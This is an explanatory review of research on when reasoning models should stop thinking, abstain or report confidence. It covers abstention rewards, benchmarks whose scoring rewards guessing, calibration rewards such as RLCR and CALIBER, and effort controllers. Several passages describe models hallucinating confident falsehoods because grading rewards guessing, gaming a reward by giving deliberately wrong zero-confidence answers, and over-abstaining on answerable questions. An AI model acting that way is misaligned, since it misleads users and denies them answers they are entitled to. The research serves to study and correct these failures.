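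In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) tested seven reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters to measure how much of this reasoning was unnecessary. Chains of thought were at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, and probably longer, yet the models typically identified the missing information within about the first quarter of the chain. In a small experiment, 83 people spent about as long on both kinds of question and recognised the unanswerable ones more reliably than any of the models did. But the people had an easier task, because they first saw examples and then chose between "answerable" and "not definitively answerable".

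These findings are compatible with the AIME results. Every AIME problem has an answer, so more thinking can complete unfinished work, and an outside rule determined whether to submit the result. On unanswerable questions, no work remains once the model has found the gap, and the model itself has to decide to stop. If it continues, much of what it writes is an attempt to work around the gap.

### Abstaining more and abstaining better

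Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four small models to stop at that point. Their reward was

0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × (n − k)/n,

where accuracy is 1 for a correct response (including abstaining when appropriate) and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the chain of thought and k is the number of the first sentence that identifies missing information. The last term penalises the share of the chain that comes after that sentence. They compared this with a reward for accuracy alone and with one that also penalised length in general.

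| Training reward | Tokens on unanswerable questions | Tokens on answerable questions | Change in accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1,261 | 1,055 | |
| Accuracy alone | 1,170 | 1,068 | −2 points |
| Accuracy, with a penalty for length | 243 | 275 | −9 points |
| Accuracy, with a penalty for continuing after finding the gap | 591 | 689 | −3 points |

The targeted penalty raised abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened the chains by 44%. However, abstention improved with all three rewards. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, so much of the improvement may have come from practice with such questions. Rewarding brevity more clearly helped the models reach similar decisions with less computation. The general length penalty reduced computation even further, but the models then answered fewer questions correctly.

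A model can abstain more often by declining questions it could have answered, so more abstention is not always an improvement. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tests for this with 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft. For 300 of them, the right response is to admit not knowing, because they concern features that the game's wiki documented only after 31 March 2025, the cut-off for the documents available to the models. The researchers also checked for signs that the models had learned these facts in training. The other 700 questions have answers in the earlier documents.

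Three of the models that Thakur and colleagues tested were specially trained to abstain. One of them, Trust-Align 3B, correctly abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was built from, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Gemma 4 31B, a much larger general-purpose model, correctly abstained on 83.3% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 95.7% of the answerable ones. Thakur and colleagues found that the special training moved all three models along the existing trade-off between answering unanswerable questions and abstaining on answerable ones, but did not improve the trade-off itself.

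To answer fewer questions it should decline and also decline fewer it should answer, a model has to get better at telling them apart. Otherwise, raising the confidence threshold reduces the first kind of error but increases the second. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the penalty for a wrong answer and on how often users ask unanswerable questions.

Thakur and colleagues also compared 13 models with thinking switched on and off. When the models had no access to documents, thinking significantly reduced correct abstention in eight of them and increased it in none. The lost abstentions most often became denials that the item existed. For example, when asked how much protection copper horse armour gives, a model might respond that the game has no such item. The researchers count this as an error because the model has no information about later versions of the game. Their conclusion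 about thinking would change if they counted denials as abstentions, so the result is weaker evidence that thinking makes models invent answers.

Further searching had a similar effect. Giving the models five passages from the documents raised average correct abstention from 17.1% to 56.4%. Letting them request up to two more rounds of passages lowered correct abstention to 46.4%, while answer accuracy rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B first abstained on a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, but after further searching it based an answer on a passage about Magma Cubes.

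### Grading that rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. With no penalty for wrong answers, the threshold for answering is zero, so a model that always guesses scores at least as well as an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argue that this is a main reason models still hallucinate, or confidently state plausible falsehoods. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth could give partial credit, but under its scoring guide, abstaining might still score below a fair answer containing a falsehood.

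The argument has two parts. First, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, creates the tendency to produce falsehoods. For instance, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the theory predicts that the pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Second, later training could teach the model to abstain on these questions, but developers choose methods and models partly by benchmark scores, which penalise abstention.

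Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can decide whether to make its best guess or to answer only when it is, for example, more than 75% sure. (The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for that threshold, but its formula, t/(1 − t) for a threshold t, gives 3.) They want established benchmarks to adopt this because a few separate hallucination tests would not outweigh all those that reward guessing.

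A later version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested the proposal on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers tried a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered the score. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty for wrong answers. With no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

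OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research, argues that even better models with search tools will never reach 100% accuracy, because some real questions have no answer. Abstention will therefore still matter. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is avoidable, contrary to what others have claimed. Their counterexample is a program that has a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else.

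Other researchers have extended the argument to training. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that reward models often favour confident, fluent answers, which further encourages guessing. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) argues that right-or-wrong rewards in reinforcement learning often make calibration worse because they don't penalise guessing.

Guessing raises benchmark scores by simple arithmetic, but it is harder to show that benchmarks cause models to guess. The experiment in *Nature* shows that a different scoring rule would favour a safeguard, but it does not show that developers would respond by building more cautious models. Kirichenko and colleagues found more direct evidence about training rewards when they tested successive versions of the open model Tülu 3. The model abstained less after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. A penalty alone would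 not solve the problem either, since a model could respond by abstaining on everything difficult, as Trust-Align 3B nearly did.

### A benchmark that penalises wrong answers

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark built by the testing company Artificial Analysis, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 subjects, including law, medicine and software. The prompt tells models to answer only if they are confident. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A second measure, the hallucination rate, is the number of wrong answers as a share of all wrong answers, partly correct answers and non-answers.

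At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, so a model that never answered would have scored zero and come fourth. GPT-5 at high effort answered 39% correctly but had a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36% correctly but had the highest net score, 4.8, because it made fewer errors.

Scores are now much higher, even though Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.2 first, with a net score of 67 and 79% of questions answered correctly. The difference implies that it answered about 12% of questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, has a hallucination rate of just 4%.

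A high hallucination rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model chooses badly when to answer. Suppose a model faces 100 questions and is sure to get 61 right, has a 60% chance on each of another 30, and has no chance on the remaining 9, which it declines. If each wrong answer loses 1 point, it should answer the 30 uncertain questions, with an expected 18 right and 12 wrong. That gives 79% correct, a net score of 67 and a hallucination rate of 57%, matching Claude Fable 5.2's figures. Declining the 30 questions would reduce its hallucination rate to zero but lower its net score to 61. If each wrong answer lost 3 points, declining would be better, scoring 61 instead of 43. The published totals don't include how likely each of Claude Fable 5.2's answers was to be right, so we can't tell from them whether it guessed too often.

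A model can also get a low hallucination rate by declining to answer almost every question. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. Kalai and colleagues criticise the fixed penalty because a 50% chance of being right is enough for some uses and far too low for others.

AA-Omniscience measures recall rather than computation. Models answer without tools, and the answers are short facts such as names, dates and numbers. The scores are therefore weak evidence of whether a model can recognise that a long calculation has gone wrong or isn't worth finishing.

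## Training models to report confidence and choose their own effort

The rules for stopping, sharing a budget and abstaining all depend on accurate probabilities, which most of the systems described so far get from an added probe, verifier or scorer. Developers can instead train the model itself to state accurate probabilities and to choose how much to think.

Reasoning models learn largely by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat attempts that received a high reward. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the model also states a confidence q. If its answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is p, whatever q is. Stating 99% gets the same expected reward as stating 10%, so this reward does not train the model to report its confidence honestly.

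### A penalty for misstated confidence

The repair is to subtract the squared error of the stated confidence, which is the Brier score for a single answer. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

reward = c − (q − c)².

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². Weighting these by p and 1 − p gives

expected reward = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term disappears only when q equals p, so honest reporting gives the highest expected reward. That reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With honest reporting, an answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.36, and one with a 30% chance has an expected reward of 0.09. Claiming 90% confidence in the first answer would lower its expected reward from 0.36 to 0.27.

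With the penalty alone, an honest report on the 60% answer would earn −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0, the highest possible score. Adding the point for correctness leaves the wrong answer at 0 but raises the 60% answer above it.

Mehul Damani and colleagues at MIT proposed the combined reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards* and call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. They prove that other scoring rules also work if the penalty has an upper limit. The logarithmic score has no limit on the penalty for a confident mistake. If it replaced the Brier score, a model that honestly reported a probability p of being correct would receive an average reward of p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is negative when p is below about 65%. When its best answer was less likely than that to be correct, the model would do better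 to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns a reward of zero. Giving correctness more weight lowers this threshold but never removes it.

Damani and colleagues tested the method on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, using 20,000 HotpotQA questions that require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed one or both of the key paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked evidence. After answering, the model wrote an analysis of its uncertainty and then a confidence figure.

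| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Six other benchmarks: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

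The correctness-only model's results are what we would expect if it always stated 100% confidence. It is right 63% of the time, its calibration error is the remaining 0.37, and its confidence is no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. On the other benchmarks, it cut the error by more than half, to 0.21, which is still large.

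Training on mathematics gave similar results. Compared with training for correctness only, RLCR cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics and from 0.49 to 0.25 on five other benchmarks. The second model distinguished right from wrong mathematics answers better than RLCR did, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. RLCR matched that AUROC when the model was first trained on 500 examples with analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1, but accuracy on the other benchmarks then fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

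Most of the improvement in calibration on HotpotQA came from the reward rather than the written analysis. Asking the model rewarded only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Without the analysis, the RLCR model still had an error of 0.09 and used 113 tokens per question instead of 249.

Weighting each answer's vote by its confidence figure also gave higher accuracy than an ordinary majority vote. But outside the training domain, the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%, the same mistake the bettor on π made with probabilities that totalled 110%. A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), also uses confidence figures that the model generates during its reasoning.

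### Different targets before and after thinking

Models trained with RLCR state their confidence only after answering, too late to help decide whether to attempt the problem. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models to estimate their confidence once before thinking and again after answering. During training, the model attempts each problem several times. The reward is higher the closer the first estimate is to the share of attempts that succeed, and the closer the second is to the result of that attempt.

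A single result would also be a valid target for the first figure, because results average out to the pass rate, but it would be noisier. The choice matters more for the second figure, because if its target were the group's success rate, the model would get no extra reward for detecting that a particular attempt had gone wrong.

The researchers trained models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 mathematics problems. The table gives the calibration error of the confidence each model stated after answering, with the smaller model first.

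| Test | Correctness only | RLCR | CALIBER | CALIBER with targets swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.21 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.03 | 0.03 / 0.02 | 0.02 / 0.09 |
| Graduate-level science | 0.61 / 0.40 | 0.15 / 0.13 | 0.09 / 0.03 | 0.12 / 0.14 |
| Trivia | 0.32 / 0.42 | 0.16 / 0.14 | 0.08 / 0.11 | 0.13 / 0.26 |
| SimpleQA | 0.79 / 0.94 | 0.55 / 0.44 | 0.30 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.54 |

CALIBER had a lower calibration error than RLCR on every test, but accuracy on mathematics was 0.9 and 1.6 points lower than with correctness-only training. Swapping the targets made calibration worse on all three tests outside mathematics. These three are better evidence than the mathematics test, which the researchers used to choose which version of each trained model to report. Calibration remained poor on SimpleQA, where the models answered 5% of questions correctly.

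Discrimination improved less consistently. CALIBER had a higher AUROC than RLCR in five of the eight comparisons. A rival method, which trains the confidence given after answering to match the success rate across a group of attempts at the same question, had a higher AUROC than RLCR in seven of the eight. That target doesn't reward spotting a failed attempt, so these confidence figures probably reflect, in large part, how difficult the question is. Thinking changed the smaller model's confidence only modestly. Outside mathematics, its confidence rose by an average of 5 points when the answer was right and fell by an average of 4 when it was wrong.

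Training both figures together was also difficult. The first figure hardly varied between attempts at the same problem, so the other rewards outweighed its training signal. Finlay and colleagues had to train it alone for 400 of the smaller model's 500 steps.

### Rewarding thought for what it adds

A confidence figure stated before thinking forecasts success with thinking. To decide whether thinking is worthwhile, a system also needs the chance of success without it, because the value of a computation is the improvement it brings minus its cost. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, turned this difference into a training reward:

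reward = ln P(y | x, z) − ln P(y | x) − γ × length of z.

Here x is the question, y the right answer, z the chain of thought and γ the penalty per token. A chain that raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 90% gets a reward of 1.50 before the length penalty, while one that raises it from 90% to 95% gets only 0.05. In each of five rounds, the model wrote four chains per question. The researchers kept the chains whose reward was above the average for that question and fine-tuned the original model on them.

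Two Llama models were tested on questions about science, common sense, arithmetic and logic. The new reward cut token use by 23% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 32% for the 8-billion one, compared with STaR, an earlier method that trains on every reasoning chain leading to a right answer, whatever its length. Accuracy was 2.7 and 1.6 points higher, though the error margins overlap. The models also adapted to difficulty, with chains up to 50% shorter on questions they could answer without reasoning.

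However, the second term of the reward doesn't affect which chains the researchers keep. The probability of answering correctly without thinking is the same for all four chains, so it cancels when the researchers compare each reward with the average reward. Training therefore favours chains that reach the answer in fewer tokens than the others, but the comparison doesn't measure whether the model needed a chain.

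Galashov, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Your Breath*, trained models at Google DeepMind to make a similar choice for every token. Instead of predicting the next token, the model can output "don't know", which gives it another step of computation. Suppose it has at most two steps and would predict the right token with probability t₁ at the first and t₂ at the second. If it outputs "don't know" with probability d, the training loss is

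−ln[(1 − d)t₁ + d t₂].

If the extra step raises the probability of the right token from 20% to 60%, always requesting it lowers the loss from 1.61 to 0.51. Requesting it doesn't lower the loss when the step wouldn't help.

Researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on web text and measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between. Perplexity was 10.67 without extra steps and 10.36 when the model had to use three extra steps before every prediction. It fell to 10.13 when the model could choose how many of the three to use. On a 2-billion-parameter model, the method needed only a third of the training data to match ordinary fine-tuning. It did not reduce computation when the model ran, because the researchers inserted all three steps after every token, whether or not the model asked for them. They did this because the steps can run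 in parallel with little delay.

### Predicting the cost and skipping poor prospects

The reasoning models that Fan and colleagues tested on exams mostly worked in order until their tokens ran out. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a model to plan for a limited number of tokens. It sees three mathematics problems and has to answer them in order within one token budget. Before each problem, it either skips it or predicts whether the solution will take fewer than 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more than 512.

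The first stage of training uses the model's own attempts as examples. The researchers label solved problems with the number of tokens the solution took, and label problems the model failed on every attempt as ones to skip. The second stage is reinforcement learning on whole exams with a budget of 1,024 tokens. The model earns a point for a problem only if its answer is right and the solution's length falls in the range it predicted. Skipping a problem earns no points but leaves more tokens for later problems.

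The table gives the average number of right answers out of three when harder problems come early. All rows use Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model.

| Training | 1,024 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Two similar stages, based on correctness only | 1.19 | 0.68 |
| ROI-Reasoning | 1.12 | 0.93 |

The benefit is a higher score from the same token budget, not lower token use. Predicting token use helped with the tighter budget and slightly lowered the score with the looser one. Part of the overall gain comes from solving problems better. Raising the budget from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens barely changed either model's score, so the budget was no longer limiting them. Yet the trained model solved 38% of the problems, compared with 21% for the original.

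The length of the model's solutions fell within its predicted range 87–92% of the time. This doesn't prove that the model can forecast difficulty, because it could be adjusting the length of its solutions to fit its predictions. The model also has to decide whether to skip a problem before working on it, and it can't reconsider a problem it has skipped.

### Separate controllers

All these methods change the model that does the reasoning. *MetaCtrl* leaves that model fixed and trains a second model, a controller with 4 billion parameters, to supervise it. At breaks between paragraphs, the controller reads the reasoning so far and chooses one of four actions. It can let the reasoning continue, or prompt the model to continue more concisely, give only the essential steps, or conclude.

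The controller receives the same penalty for every wrong answer. For a right answer, it receives a fixed reward plus a bonus, which is largest for the shortest right attempt at that problem and zero for the longest. A short wrong attempt therefore never earns more than a long right one.

With the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model used in training, the controller raised average accuracy by 4.7 points across seven benchmarks and cut output length by 53%. It also worked on models it had not trained with. For Qwen3-14B, accuracy rose by 2.9 points and output length fell by 50%. For a 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy on four benchmarks was almost unchanged and output length fell by 46%. When the researchers replaced the small trained controller with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion parameters, accuracy fell by 7.6 points.

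A separate controller can respond to how the reasoning is going, whereas ROI-Reasoning has to predict how much computation it will need before it starts. Developers can also reuse the controller with a new model without retraining either. It also avoids some of the accuracy loss that retraining can cause. On four benchmarks, TokenSkip and CoT-Valve, which retrain the 7-billion-parameter model to write less, lowered its accuracy from 53% to 47% and 48%, while the controller raised it to 59%. However, the controller's reward counts only the tokens that the reasoning model writes, not the computation needed to read them at every break.

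Dahal and colleagues used prompts instead of training for their controller, which manages a whole agent run. The controller first lists possible next steps without being given the remaining budget, so that it considers steps that would use a lot of it. It then weighs the steps against that budget. On the benchmark of rebuilding programs, their system scored 71.5% with GPT-5.5, compared with 63.7% for the simpler agent, which stopped early, and 58.0% for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. With Claude Opus 4.8, it scored 67.2%, only slightly above the 65.5% for Anthropic's Claude Code.

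### Effort settings in products

In current products, the model decides how much to think, and the user can push it to think more or less. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude decides for each request whether deeper reasoning would improve the answer. It may answer a simple factual question immediately, but it reasons longer about a difficult debugging task. In a task with many tool calls, Claude usually does most of its thinking right after the user's message and may skip thinking when it only has to process a tool's output.

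The effort setting has five levels:

| Level | Effect on thinking |
|---|---|
| Low | Minimal, with none for simple tasks where speed matters |
| Medium | Moderate, and sometimes none for simple queries |
| High | On most requests that benefit from it |
| Extra high | More often and deeper than at high |
| Max | Most often and deepest, with no limit on length |

The default effort level is high for most models and medium for Claude Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. No level guarantees that Claude will think about a particular request, although Anthropic previously said that Claude always thinks at the top two levels. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, developers can no longer switch thinking off or set a token budget for it, but they can still cap the total length of the output.

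Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that effort influences not only thinking but also how many files Claude reads, how much it checks its work and how far it goes before consulting the user. At low effort, Claude is more likely to ask for missing context than to spend tokens looking for it. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *migration guide* warns that the maximum level can bring diminishing returns and overthinking on simpler tasks.

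Other AI companies offer similar controls. OpenAI offers up to seven effort levels, from none to max, and its models adapt to the difficulty of the task within each level. OpenAI recommends extra-high effort only when a developer's own tests show a clear benefit. Google offers up to four levels, from minimal to high. Gemini 3.8 Flash has three of them and defaults to medium.

None of this documentation covers how well the models' choices match the benefit of thinking, or how the developers trained them to choose. Average token use can't show whether a model thinks on the right requests. Suppose thinking would help with 300 of 1,000 requests, and a model thinks on 300. The average would be the same whether it picked exactly the right ones or almost none of them. A proper test would run each request several times with thinking and several times without, then check whether the model chose to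 think where the improvement justified the extra computation.

Outside researchers can't easily run that test on the newest models. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 return an error when a developer tries to disable thinking, and GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't accept "none" as an effort level. Researchers can compare effort levels, as Sun, Kwon and colleagues did, or prompt the model to answer directly. But Anthropic notes that such prompts don't reliably reduce thinking on Haiku 5.5, and advises developers to measure the effect on their own requests.
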